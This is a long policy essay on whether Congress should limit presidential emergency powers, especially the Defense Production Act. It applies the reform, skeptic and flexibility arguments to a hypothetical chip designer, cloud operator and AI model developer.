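This explains much of their distrust of procedural limits, because a president who can waive a limit, or fit nearly any project within the definition, does not need to break the law. R Street says that subsidies encourage companies to invest in lobbying. If so, the companies that benefit would probably lobby for renewal too, and requiring Congress to vote on renewal might do little to restrain the president. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorizations of the DPA since 1950. The current revision, H.R. 7688, could also enlarge the Act while tightening some of its procedures. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would expand the definition of national defense to emphasize public health events.

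The critics differ on how much to remove. An opinion article in The Fulcrum urges Congress to review the emergency powers a president might use to take control of an election and to repeal those that are not demonstrably necessary. R Street accepts that the DPA may have a place in wartime. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* would let the president keep acting alone in a narrow set of cases directly tied to defense. Newer uses would need congressional action or would expire on a deadline. For the three firms, that might mean keeping priority orders for military chips while removing any power to make the developer change its model.

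Many people want both kinds of reform. The Cato Institute has proposed that emergencies expire after 20 days without approval and that Congress ban the use of IEEPA for tariffs. The ACLU's *It's Past Time Congress Reined in the President's Emergency Powers* treats changes to the NEA as a first step toward overhauling the powers themselves. In a 2024 letter published by the Niskanen Center, R Street, the Brennan Center, POGO and 32 other groups asked Congress to pass the 30-day rule.

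The DPA's history partly supports the stricter group, because it shows that removing a power leaves officials with less to waive or reinterpret. The power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, so a president who wants a company's model today has to argue from the disputed wording of Title I. But removing a power also leaves officials without it in a crisis that calls for it, which is why even critics as severe as R Street make an exception for war.

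### An illustrative statute for the three firms

The five clauses below illustrate how these proposals could be combined and applied to the chip designer, the cloud operator and the model developer. No member of Congress has introduced them as a bill. They would cover every order to any of the three firms under the DPA or a declared emergency, so a president could not avoid them by relying on Title I.

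| Guardrail | Illustrative clause | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | An order ends after 30 days. Congress may extend it by up to six months at a time, for no more than two years in total. Contracts under the order end with it. | Orders stop on time, and officials do not reissue them under a new name or another statute. |
| Approval by Congress | An extension needs a joint resolution that names the firms and the powers. Any member can force a vote. Without approval, the president may not issue new orders over the same events. | Congress votes before the deadline, and presidents drop or narrow orders they could not defend there. |
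| Court review | The emergency must be sudden, unexpected and too urgent for ordinary legislation. If a firm or a displaced customer sues, the government must support its case with substantial evidence, and the court must rule within 21 days. | Judges examine the facts and rule before the order has done its work, and the government obeys. |
| Disclosure duties | The president reports each order to the responsible committees within 48 hours and publishes a version within 30 days. No firm has to obey an unreported order. | Committees know about every order before they vote, and reports keep arriving after public attention fades. |
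| Ban on forced sharing | No order may require a firm to give data or model weights to another firm or to the government. | No firm gives up data or weights against its will, whichever statute officials cite. |

A reform paper in Just Security, a law and policy journal, examines how an unscrupulous president might use emergency powers. It is sensible to judge these clauses the same way, because a limit that works only when the president wants to comply adds little to self-restraint.

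The two-year cap is shorter than Goitein's five-year limit because a developer that lost its computing time for five years would probably have no business to return to. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* suggests four to five years for laws that Congress passes in response to a crisis, but Congress has at least debated those laws. The approval clause requires a simple majority because Ackerman's higher thresholds would depend on rules that either chamber could drop.

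Success is hardest to measure for the approval clause. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2019), the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations under an earlier version of the ARTICLE ONE Act, though they might be fewer or shorter. A high approval rate would not prove that the clause had failed, because presidents might have stopped asking for things Congress would refuse. But if Congress approved everything and presidents asked for as much as before, the vote would be a formality.

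The court review clause gives judges a definition to enforce, which the NEA does not. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, complains that presidents have tried to turn these powers into blank checks. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, he argued that courts should hold them to the ordinary meaning of "emergency", a sudden and unexpected crisis. The substantial evidence standard comes from the Brennan Center's proposal for the Insurrection Act, the law on using troops at home. Under that standard, judges would decide whether a reasonable person could accept the government's evidence, rather than simply replace the president's judgment with their own. Diamond would have courts hold evidentiary hearings and allow broad discovery when a president repeatedly abuses emergency powers. Chachko, in Notice & Comment, another legal blog, proposes a presumption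 that could also help. Judges would presume that a broad emergency statute grants no new powers over a matter that a more specific law, such as a separation law, ordinarily governs.

The disclosure clause gives a president a reason to report orders, because an unreported order could not be enforced. This is a weak safeguard when a firm likes the order, as it may. A cloud operator with a profitable government contract has no reason to complain about a missing report, and the customers it turned away might not know that the order exists. The committees could ask the operator directly, but they would first have to suspect that there was an unreported order.

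Congress could borrow wording from the ARTICLE ONE Act to keep a vague new emergency power from repealing the five clauses by accident. Under that wording, a later law overrides the Act only if it names the Act and states that it overrides it.

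## The view that law gives way and only politics restrains

The five clauses would protect the chip designer, the cloud operator and the model developer only if legislators, judges and officials enforced them during a crisis. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at the University of Chicago and Harvard, doubt that they would. Their book *The Executive Unbound After the Madisonian Republic* (2011) argues that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world. Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, reviews their claim that statutes, Congress and the courts do not meaningfully constrain the president. Posner and Vermeule think politics still does. If they are right, the fate of the three firms would depend much more on the president's popularity than on how well Congress had drafted the clauses.

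### Schmitt and the exception

The argument builds on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the Weimar Republic. In 1922 he wrote that "sovereign is he who decides on the exception", meaning that real power belongs to whoever can suspend the normal rules. Criddle (2010), in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, explains that Schmitt reasoned that because nobody can foresee the details of an emergency, the sovereign must be free to decide both whether one exists and how to end it. Schmitt later embraced National Socialism, but Samples, in *After The Rule Of Law*, notes that Posner and Vermeule draw on work he published before the Weimar Republic fell.

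In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule also set aside most of his philosophy. They keep a practical claim about timing, that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a modern crisis, and test it against the aftermath of September 11 and the financial crisis of 2008.

### How power moves to the president

Congress has little reason to write good emergency rules before a crisis. Nobody knows whom the rules will help or hurt, so no group of legislators pushes hard for them. Congress also cannot list every future danger, so it either writes nothing or uses vague standards that judges struggle to enforce. Anger at a president sometimes produces stricter laws, as it did after Watergate, but the anger fades, the coalition behind the law breaks up, and Congress loses the will to enforce it. Posner and Vermeule count the National Emergencies Act among these laws.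 Reformers blame its failure mainly on drafting, while Posner and Vermeule put more of the blame on the legislators who had to use it.

Suppose a cyberattack then shuts down part of the power grid, and the president wants the three firms to work on a single defensive project. The president has the intelligence reports and can act within hours, while Congress has to work through committees and two chambers with 535 voting members. Executive officials therefore move first, using whatever statutes they can find and often reading them broadly.

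| What the law said | What officials did or proposed |
|---|---|
| A 1917 law covered trade with wartime enemies | In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt used it to declare a national bank holiday |
| A 1932 law let the Federal Reserve make emergency loans to companies other than banks | In 2008 it offered the insurer AIG $85 billion in a deal that put 79.9 percent of AIG's stock in a trust for the Treasury, and it replaced the chief executive |
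| The 2008 bailout law covered "financial institutions" | The Treasury used the money to rescue carmakers |
| The same law limited executive pay at companies that took the money | The Obama administration proposed passing the money through separate entities to avoid the limits |
| A deposit insurance law capped an agency's exposure at $30 billion | The Obama administration read it as allowing up to $850 billion |

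Posner and Vermeule find the carmaker rescue legally sound and call the last two readings questionable at best. The AIG deal is the closest to recombination. Congress had authorized loans, but the government got most of AIG's stock and the power to choose who ran the company. A president could try a similar deal with the cloud operator under Title III of the DPA, which also authorizes loans.

Officials next ask Congress for more power, and Congress usually trims the request but grants its core. In September 2001 the White House wanted open-ended authority to "deter and pre-empt terrorism", and Congress limited the use of force to those connected with the attacks. In 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion to spend with no judicial review. The House voted the plan down, stock markets plunged, and within days Congress passed a version that allowed some review but also gave the Treasury powers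 it had not asked for, including the power to buy shares in distressed firms. On this account, legislators give way because doing nothing looks unacceptable, the president's plan is the obvious one to vote on, and nobody wants to be blamed for blocking it.

Judges face similar pressure. They usually have less information than the government and do not want to be seen obstructing an emergency measure. *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (Vermeule, 2009) describes two ways American law then exempts the executive. A legal "black hole" is an area with no court review. In a "grey hole", review exists on paper, but judges apply it so leniently that it barely constrains the government. Vermeule considers both unavoidable. The court review clause could easily become a grey hole, even with its substantial evidence standard.

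The evidence on American judges is less clear than this suggests. Posner and Vermeule cite work by Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, who found judges highly deferential in administrative cases after September 11. Epstein, in *Regulatory Pluralism*, tested whether lower courts became more deferential in such cases after the attacks and found no evidence that they did. Both findings can be correct if judges were already highly deferential before the attacks. In that case, the courts' usual deference would be a bigger problem for the three firms than the emergency itself.

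Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *Terror in the Balance: Security, Liberty, and the Courts*, argue that judges should give the government wide latitude in emergencies. According to the Brennan Center's summary of their argument, executives make no more mistakes in a crisis than at other times, but courts do. A reader can reject the advice that judges should defer and still accept the prediction that they will.

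### Whether extra limits would help

Posner and Vermeule expect little from expiry dates, reports and oversight boards. Parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law of 2001, were due to lapse in 2005. Congress extended them twice for short periods while the administration bet that senators would not let them lapse. Congress then made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent, with a Senate vote of 89 to 10. Posner and Vermeule say that reports to Congress become huge documents that few people read. The 2008 bailout law created a board to review the Treasury secretary's decisions and made the secretary a member of it. They also doubt that adding more limits helps, because each overseer can leave the job to the others.

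This record is a serious warning about the expiry and disclosure clauses, but it is less informative about the approval clause. The bailout law let Congress block the second $350 billion by passing a resolution of disapproval, which the president could veto, and the Senate rejected the resolution by 52 votes to 42. Under the approval clause, by contrast, the power would end if Congress did nothing. Posner and Vermeule themselves consider the disapproval procedure weaker than a sunset. They also say they take current institutions as given and leave aside proposals to improve how Congress works, so they have not shown that every redesign would fail.

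Their point about vague standards is weakest against the ban on forced sharing, because a judge could apply the ban without deciding how serious the emergency is. But the AIG deal shows how officials might get around it. They could have the developer load its model onto machines that the cloud operator runs under federal direction, and then argue that nobody "gave" the weights to anyone. Congress could prevent this by defining a transfer to include hosting and remote access, though officials may find another way around the ban.

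Posner and Vermeule, in *Inside or Outside the System?*, criticize what they call the inside/outside fallacy, in which a scholar describes officials as self-interested and then relies on the same officials to adopt a public-spirited solution. This criticism also challenges the whole project of reform, because anyone who expects Congress to give in during a crisis has to explain why it would pass the five clauses at all. The Watergate example is part of an answer, since legislators do sometimes restrain presidents when the public is angry enough, but that leaves open who would enforce the clauses ten years later.

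### What politics can restrain

Politics restrains presidents partly because voters cannot see their motives. In *The Credible Executive*, Posner and Vermeule (2006) consider a president who wants emergency powers for good reasons. A president with bad reasons would make the same speeches, so voters and legislators may refuse both. The honest president can try to win trust by accepting constraints that a dishonest one would be reluctant to accept. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, put two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the War and Navy departments, where they could raise the alarm if the war effort strayed from the public interest. Presidents can also use independent commissions and make decisions more openly.

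The two crises of George W. Bush's presidency fit this account fairly well. After September 11, his administration claimed constitutional power to override statutes, but during the 2008 financial crisis it made no such claims and went to Congress for authority. Posner and Vermeule attribute the change to Bush's loss of popularity and credibility, and to the more obvious winners and losers in a bailout, rather than to the difference in law between security and financial crises. Samples concludes that the president they describe is "not really unbound."

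Political restraint would be uneven across the three firms. A popular president would face little of it in the weeks after the grid attack, when the government would most likely ask for a copy of the weights. Voters would probably notice if the government took over a famous AI company, but they might never hear that the cloud operator had set aside most of its machines for federal work and turned away a dozen startups. Political restraint therefore depends on disclosure, which the president has little reason to volunteer. Even if Posner and Vermeule are right about courts and Congress, a reporting duty could matter, as long as journalists or rival politicians read the reports.

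### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, accepts that officials will sometimes go beyond the law in a crisis and asks how the law can survive it. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he proposed that officials who believe a grave danger requires an illegal act should commit it openly, admit that it was illegal, and leave the public to judge. The public might ratify the act, for example through a law protecting the officials from liability. If it refused, the officials could face prosecution or lawsuits.

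Under this approach, Congress could write the ban on forced sharing without an emergency exception. A president who thought the weights were vital to restoring the grid would take them, publicly admit breaking the law, and ask Congress for forgiveness. Nobody would need to stretch the word "give", and the ban would mean the same thing in the next crisis. The risk that Congress would refuse should also discourage a president with a weak case.

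Presidents rarely make that kind of admission. Abraham Lincoln is the usual example, because he asked whether it was better to break one law than to let all the others fail. But Bradley and Morrison (2013), in *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint*, point out that this was his backup argument and that he mainly claimed to have acted within the Constitution. Congress later ratified what he had done and gave him new powers. Posner and Vermeule would expect the same of any Congress still frightened by the crisis. Congress's decision would also come too late to help the developer much. A refusal to ratify could lead to officials being punished, but it could not guarantee that every copy of the weights had been deleted.

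### How law works without a judge

The main replies to Posner and Vermeule concern what happens inside the government before any case reaches court. A president who wants to ration computing time needs someone at the Commerce Department to write the rated orders, a lawyer to approve them, and company staff to carry them out. Each of these people may ask whether the orders are legal.

Bradley and Morrison cite a count of nearly 32,000 lawyers in executive departments and agencies in 2009. Many are career officials who serve under presidents of both parties, and all learned in law school to take legal limits seriously. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions that other departments treat as binding unless the attorney general or the president overrules them, which seldom happens.

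The best example of such resistance is a 2004 dispute over a secret warrantless surveillance program that the White House considered very important. The attorney general, his deputy and the head of the Office of Legal Counsel refused to certify the program as legal without changes. When the White House threatened to go ahead anyway, they prepared to resign, along with the director of the FBI. The White House then accepted the changes. No court had ordered them, and the public did not know about the program, so neither a court ruling nor public opinion at the time can explain the retreat. Fear of the scandal that mass resignations would cause may have played a part, but the officials were ready to resign because they thought the program was illegal.

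Law can also make an action politically riskier. Opponents in Congress can attack a president for breaking the law as well as for making a bad choice, and they can hold hearings or, in an extreme case, threaten impeachment. Bradley and Morrison add that a president who defends an action in legal terms is easier to hold to those terms later. If a president said in March that the government could demand computing time because the order left the developer's weights alone, demanding the weights in June would look opportunistic.

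Richard Pildes, a law professor at New York University, argues that even if presidents obey the law only when it benefits them, as Posner and Vermeule assume, they would comply far more often than the theory implies. One reason, which Bradley and Morrison also cite, is that officials in a huge bureaucracy rely on law to know who may do what. Pildes also considers the evidence for a legally unconstrained presidency thin. The Claremont Review of Books disputes the book's picture of a passive Congress, noting that Democrats were reluctant to give President Obama more power to cancel spending. But that example comes from ordinary politics, where Posner and Vermeule's claim about Congress is weakest anyway.

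These replies show that law has some influence, but how much is hard to say. Bradley and Morrison expressly do not claim that the constraint is sufficient, and one of their own cases shows that government lawyers, who can stop a president, can also supply the legal reading a president needs. In 2011 the Obama administration continued military operations in Libya beyond the 60 days that the War Powers Resolution allows. Its lawyers argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". Many critics found this unconvincing, but the operation continued.

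The restraint also depends on whether breaking the law has bad consequences for the president. Leiter (2025), in *Trump is the Holmesian "Bad Man" on steroids*, argues that President Trump resembles the "bad man" described by the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about law only as a source of penalties. Leiter cites the shutdown of the U.S. Agency for International Development, which Congress had funded. Bradley and Morrison would still call such a president legally constrained if an act's illegality made him expect worse consequences from it. But a president who expects no penalty, and whose lawyers will not resign, has little reason to obey the law.

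The three firms could provide some of that political restraint themselves. In 2004 the White House needed the signatures of officials who were willing to resign. Similarly, a president who wants the weights needs the developer's cooperation, or at least its passwords and engineers. If the ban gives the firm a clear right to refuse, its lawyers can advise it to wait for the government to sue. The Supreme Court's rulings against the steel seizure and the recent tariffs suggest that the firm might win. But a firm that depends on federal contracts may comply rather than risk losing them.

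### Evidence from other countries

September 11 and the 2008 financial crisis are only two cases, both American and both under the same president. Cross-country studies cover many more emergencies, though their questions are somewhat different.

In *The Bound Executive* (2021), Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg examined Posner and Vermeule's thesis by surveying how more than 100 countries responded to the COVID-19 pandemic. In many countries, legislatures, courts and regional governments checked the national executive during the emergency. In April 2020, for instance, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service could not keep tracking infected people's phones unless parliament legislated for it. This is good evidence against the claim that courts and legislatures always act too late.

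The pandemic survey is weaker evidence about a cyberattack. The pandemic lasted for months and governments published infection figures, so the executive had less of an advantage in speed and secrecy. Lockdowns also affected nearly everybody, which gave legislators and judges a large audience for their objections. An order to three AI companies, based on classified intelligence, would have neither the public evidence nor the large audience. The survey can also record that a court intervened, but it cannot easily show how the government would have behaved otherwise.

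About nine in ten of the world's constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared these provisions with what happened after natural disasters. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, even after adjusting for the severity of the disaster. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result on deaths, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

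These patterns would be surprising if legal wording made no difference. But a long history of domineering rulers may give a country both an emergency clause that grants broad powers and poor disaster relief, and statistical controls can remove only some of this confounding.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied longer-term damage in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative risk and does not mean that three-quarters of emergencies end in decline. The cause is also uncertain, because a leader who already plans to weaken democracy may declare an emergency to do it, and a severe crisis may lead to both the emergency and the decline. The finding supports the reformers' worry about emergencies, but it does not show that tighter limits would have prevented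 the decline.

Applying this evidence to the five clauses requires several further assumptions. Most of the constitutions that Bjørnskov and Voigt studied are harder to change than an act of Congress, and the United States Constitution has no general emergency provision to compare with theirs. Governments that accept limits may also be the ones that would have behaved well without them, so adopting their rules might not lead other governments to behave the same way. A study that counts declared emergencies would also miss orders under Title I of the DPA, which need no declaration.

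## The view that tight limits would weaken security or safety

Posner and Vermeule expect legal limits to fail in a crisis. Defenders of broad emergency powers worry instead that the limits might work just when the government needs to act. An attacker would benefit if the chip designer, the cloud operator and the model developer could all refuse an order, or if the order lapsed halfway through the work. These two objections are in tension, because a limit that officials can always evade does little damage to national security. The case for flexibility therefore depends on the five clauses working at least some of the time.

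### Dangers that nobody can list in advance

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for this view in *The Federalist 23*, published in December 1787 to urge New Yorkers to support the new Constitution. He wrote that it is "impossible to foresee or define the extent and variety of national exigencies", or therefore the means needed to meet them, so he thought it unwise to put "constitutional shackles" on the power responsible for defense. He pointed to the Congress of the day, which could demand men and money from the states but relied on their good faith to supply them, and he judged that this arrangement had failed. A modern defender of this view could make the same argument about a government that relies on the goodwill of three AI companies.

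But Hamilton was defending the powers of the federal government as a whole, and the Constitution gave many of them, such as raising armies, to Congress. He also told readers to examine how the government was built and to reject any plan that made it unfit to hold such powers. His argument is therefore weak against requirements for congressional approval or court review, which concern who decides. It is strongest against the ban on forced sharing, which rules out one means of defense however grave the danger. Even there, a statute is less restrictive than a constitutional clause, because Congress can repeal it if there is time.

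The history of the DPA supports his point about foresight. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of the Defense Production Act*, a briefing from a business research group, says the law's flexibility helps presidents respond to emergencies that are hard to foresee. In 2022, for example, after a major factory closed, the Biden administration used the Act to speed up supplies of ingredients and packaging for infant formula, a use that Congress probably didn't anticipate when it passed the law in 1950.

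The modern version of the argument is mostly about speed. Congress can be slow even when almost everyone agrees. GovCon Wire reported that the Senate passed this year's stopgap funding bill by 90 votes to 6 on August 8, and that the House cleared it by 370 to 48 on September 1, 24 days later. Congress can move faster in a crisis than it did here, when the deadline was still weeks away. In 2008, it revised and passed the bank bailout within days of voting it down. But even days could be too long against a cyberattack that spreads in hours.

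Legislators may also lack the information they need to vote. According to a 2026 article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, AI labs increasingly know what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse do. If thieves stole a model during that time, Congress would be voting on a danger that only the developer understood.

### The industrial case

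Other defenders are more concerned with manufacturing capacity than with sudden attacks. Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, wants Congress to keep the DPA and use it to expand the defense industry. In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, she notes that American aluminum production roughly doubled between 1950 and 1954, while the government was using the new law to expand supply. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates used the Act's highest priority rating to get steel for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs in Iraq. Schadlow also argues that broad definitions of national security let agencies respond faster to new threats.

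The administration has requested $30.4 billion to use these powers in fiscal 2027, 23 times the fiscal 2026 total of $1.32 billion. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), shows that the request's largest items are critical chemicals, strategic materials, and missiles and munitions. Microelectronics would get $1.78 billion, including money for advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. AI chips also need advanced packaging, so some of the money could reach the chip designer's suppliers. The spending categories do not include data centers or AI models.

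Most of this money may never arrive. About 98 percent of the request was for mandatory funds, which the administration hoped to get through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster. On November 23 Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress had run out of time for reconciliation (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). Senate appropriators had moved only about $69 billion of the Pentagon's $350 billion mandatory request into regular annual funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Congress can evidently restrain Title III by withholding money, whatever the Act allows, but a Title I order to a company that already has chips or computing time to sell needs much less money.

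The Pentagon's plan for coordinating its spending matters more to the three firms than the total amount. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes an Economic Defense Unit that would bring all the department's economic tools into "a unified strategy". It lists DPA investments among the tools for taking ownership stakes. A defender of flexibility would call this coordination good management, but it could also help recombine the three firms.

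The government is already using the DPA to bring competing weapons makers together. In a determination published in the Federal Register (2026) in June, President Trump found that bottlenecks in munitions production could threaten national defense and authorized the defense secretary to arrange voluntary agreements under section 708. Michael Cadenazzi, who heads industrial base policy at the Pentagon, said the purpose was to deliver munitions faster, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions* (2026). ExecutiveGov quotes him calling the authority "a way for us to communicate and leverage industry."

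Agencies made 222 Title III investments worth about $3.2 billion between 2018 and 2024, but Schadlow found no comprehensive study of whether they strengthened the defense industry. Looser limits also would not fix much of the delay she describes, because contracting offices are short of staff and expertise. In one snapshot of fiscal 2025, agencies had committed only about 18 percent of $2 billion in DPA funds.

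Voluntary agreements are an exception, because their safeguards take time. Before detailed drafting can start, the sponsoring department has to involve the attorney general, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency and Congress. Agencies set up only three such agreements from 2018 to 2024. Schadlow wants Congress to simplify the process, and anyone who hopes to use it in an AI emergency would have good reason to agree.

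### The safety case

In an AI emergency, the danger could be the model itself or someone who has stolen it. Suppose thieves copy the developer's weights and run them on rented machines. The developer knows how the model behaves, the cloud operator can see which customers are running unusual jobs, and the chip designer may know who bought the chips. None of them could easily find the stolen copy alone. The government would want to combine the three companies' information within hours, and perhaps let outside experts study the weights for weaknesses.

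Several writers saw the DPA as a tool for AI safety before the disputes of 2026. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) ranked it among the most promising existing laws for tracking and licensing advanced models, though they thought a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. That same year, the Center for American Progress listed the DPA and emergency powers among the White House's options. Both wrote while President Biden's reporting order was still in force.

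The best-known call for a joint national project also came in 2024, in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that the government would be running a project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028, and he doubted that private startups could keep the technology secure. He thought the project might be a joint venture with the cloud companies and AI labs, which would deliberately recombine a separated industry.

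Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust law may deter labs from collaborating. Official clearance is of little use when labs need to act quickly, because antitrust agencies often take months to issue advisory opinions, according to an August article in Just Security.

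A coordinated pause shows the problem most clearly. In 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. A court could see this as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which is ordinarily illegal whatever the reason. Firm commitments, notices to competitors and penalties for cheating would make the pause more effective but also make the agreement easier to prove.

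The antitrust defense in a section 708 voluntary agreement could remove much of this risk. But a reckless lab could decline to join, and the government would then need some power to compel it. Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross set danger thresholds. He does not want a general antitrust exemption for AI labs, so his position only partly supports the case for open-ended presidential power.

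How much the five clauses would hinder the government depends on what the emergency requires. A pause requires no transfer of weights. The president could try to enforce one by using the allocation power to deny computing time for large training runs, and the ban on forced sharing would not prevent this. But the ban could hinder the hunt for a stolen model. The illustrative version covers "data" as well as weights, so it would block an emergency order for the cloud operator's customer logs. Investigators could still seek a warrant, but that might be slow if the copy kept moving between providers. Congress could fix this fault in the clause by exempting security records.

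The ban is hardest to defend when a dangerous model's developer will not cooperate or its systems are no longer secure. Testing the model on the developer's machines might then be impossible or unreliable, which would give the government a good reason to take a copy. But each new copy would give thieves another target, so the choice is not obvious even on safety grounds.

### Acting first and voting later

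Reformers answer the argument about speed by noting that the president could act without a vote for the first 30 days. On the first morning, the president could order the cloud operator to reserve machines for defensive work. The court review clause would not delay this, since the order would stay in force while a judge considered it. This is a good answer for any emergency in which the urgent work takes days or weeks.

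Defenders of flexibility can reply that companies will not invest on the basis of a power that may soon disappear. The Department of War says it negotiated long-term agreements with missile makers to give them the assurance they need to expand production. The Senate Appropriations Committee makes a similar point about money in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, writing that progress depends on "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases". A chip designer asked to build a new production line would want the same assurance, but under the illustrative statute its contract could end with the order after 30 days.

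The DPA itself currently offers little certainty. Its last extension added only about ten weeks, and its main powers lapsed for a time in the autumn of 2025. A power can also expire without Congress deciding to end it, because legislators are deadlocked over something unrelated.

The investment argument is weaker against short orders than against short funding. Congress could keep the underlying law in force for years while making each order brief, and could let companies finish contracts they signed in good faith or be compensated for them. H.R. 7688 partly follows this approach by extending the Act to 2031 while narrowing the use of Title I. But the Congressional Research Service explains that the bill would also limit each subsidy to one year, with renewals of up to 180 days. Those limits could cause the uncertainty defenders complain about.

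A factory takes years to build, which gives Congress time to vote on it. Tight limits would cause more difficulty for projects that start in an emergency and run for several months, such as training a new model to find and repair flaws in the power grid's software. If Congress refused an extension after 30 days, the government might have an unfinished model, and the cloud operator's other customers would have lost a month of computing time for nothing. The president could reduce that risk by asking Congress for approval in the first week.

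### Where the three views part

Reformers mostly disagree with skeptics such as Posner and Vermeule about what officials, legislators and judges will do in an emergency. Defenders of flexibility worry more about what happens if the limits work. They have not written about all five points below, so parts of the last column extend their arguments to the three firms.

| Disputed point | Reformers | Skeptics of legal limits | Defenders of flexibility |
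|---|---|---|---|
| Do powers stay within their purpose and end on time? | They can, if the law defines the purpose and makes expiry the default | Officials stretch the wording and Congress renews the power | Narrow purposes miss new dangers, and early expiry disrupts long projects |
| Does Congress refuse? | Sometimes, if a power ends unless members vote for it | Rarely, while the public is frightened and the president is popular | It may refuse or stall when the need is real |
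| Do courts act in time? | They can, with a clear standard and a deadline | Judges defer to the government or arrive too late | Judges may block a necessary order because they know less about the threat |
| Can the law bar forced sharing? | Yes, because a flat ban is easy for a judge to apply | Officials will find an arrangement that the ban does not name | Perhaps, but a ban without exceptions could block the response to a dangerous or stolen model |
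| Does pressure bypass all of these limits? | Less often, if firms have a clear legal right to refuse | Often, unless the political cost is high | Tight formal limits may push officials toward informal pressure |

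## Whether emergency powers stay within their purpose and end on time

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917 to stop Americans from doing business with Germany and its allies. Over the next sixty years, presidents used it to close American banks, collect privately held gold, restrict consumer credit and limit what companies could invest abroad. A law separating chips, cloud and models would leave many emergency statutes in place, and a later president might use them for purposes Congress never considered.

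### From enemy trade to tariffs

The 1917 Act let the president regulate foreign exchange and related banking during the war, but it exempted credit for business wholly within the United States. When Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, the country was at peace and depositors were rushing to withdraw their money. He relied on the Act to close all the banks, although Herbert Hoover's lawyers had doubted that it allowed this.

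Three days later Congress approved what Roosevelt had done and amended the Act to match his stretched reading of it. The Emergency Banking Act removed the domestic exemption and made the powers available in any national emergency the president declared. The House debated the bill for about 40 minutes, and most members had not seen a printed copy.

Later presidents needed only a declared emergency, and President Truman's 1950 declaration over Korea stayed in force for decades. Lyndon Johnson relied on it in 1968 to limit American companies' foreign investment. In 1971 Richard Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on many imports. When importers sued, the government defended the surcharge under the 1917 Act, and in 1975 an appeals court agreed that a power to "regulate" imports could include a temporary charge on them.

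In 1977 Congress confined the Trading with the Enemy Act to declared wars, apart from programs already running, such as the Cuban embargo. For peacetime it created the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. IEEPA did not include the power to control purely domestic transactions or to take ownership of property. In 2001 Congress restored a limited power to confiscate property when the United States is under attack or at war. It has not restored the power over domestic transactions, so neither law gives a peacetime president control over the three firms' dealings with one another.

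The foreign side of the power kept growing. In February 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to put tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing drugs and migration, and in April he extended tariffs to most of the world, citing trade deficits. No president had used the law for tariffs in the 47 years since Congress passed it. His lawyers pointed out that Congress had copied its words about regulating imports from the 1917 Act, and that a court had already read them to cover Nixon's surcharge. The Supreme Court later rejected the argument, but a doubtful reading of one statute had passed into its replacement because the drafters reused a phrase. A separation law that borrowed wording from the Defense Production Act (DPA) could inherit old readings in the same way.

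### How "national defense" grew

Presidents have had less need to stretch the DPA because Congress has repeatedly widened its definition of national defense. The original definition covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly concerned with national defense". This was broad and partly circular, but it was at least oriented toward the military. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security and infrastructure aid to foreign countries in 2009.

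The Act's uses also broadened. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used it for pandemic supplies. President Biden later used it for infant formula and clean energy, which some members of Congress opposed. In April 2026 President Trump determined that capacity to transport, process and store natural gas was essential to national defense. His October memorandum, signed twelve days before the midterm elections, added petroleum exploration, production and refining. EconoTimes reported that it named no projects. The administration said the money would raise refinery output and lower fuel prices, though experts were skeptical, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

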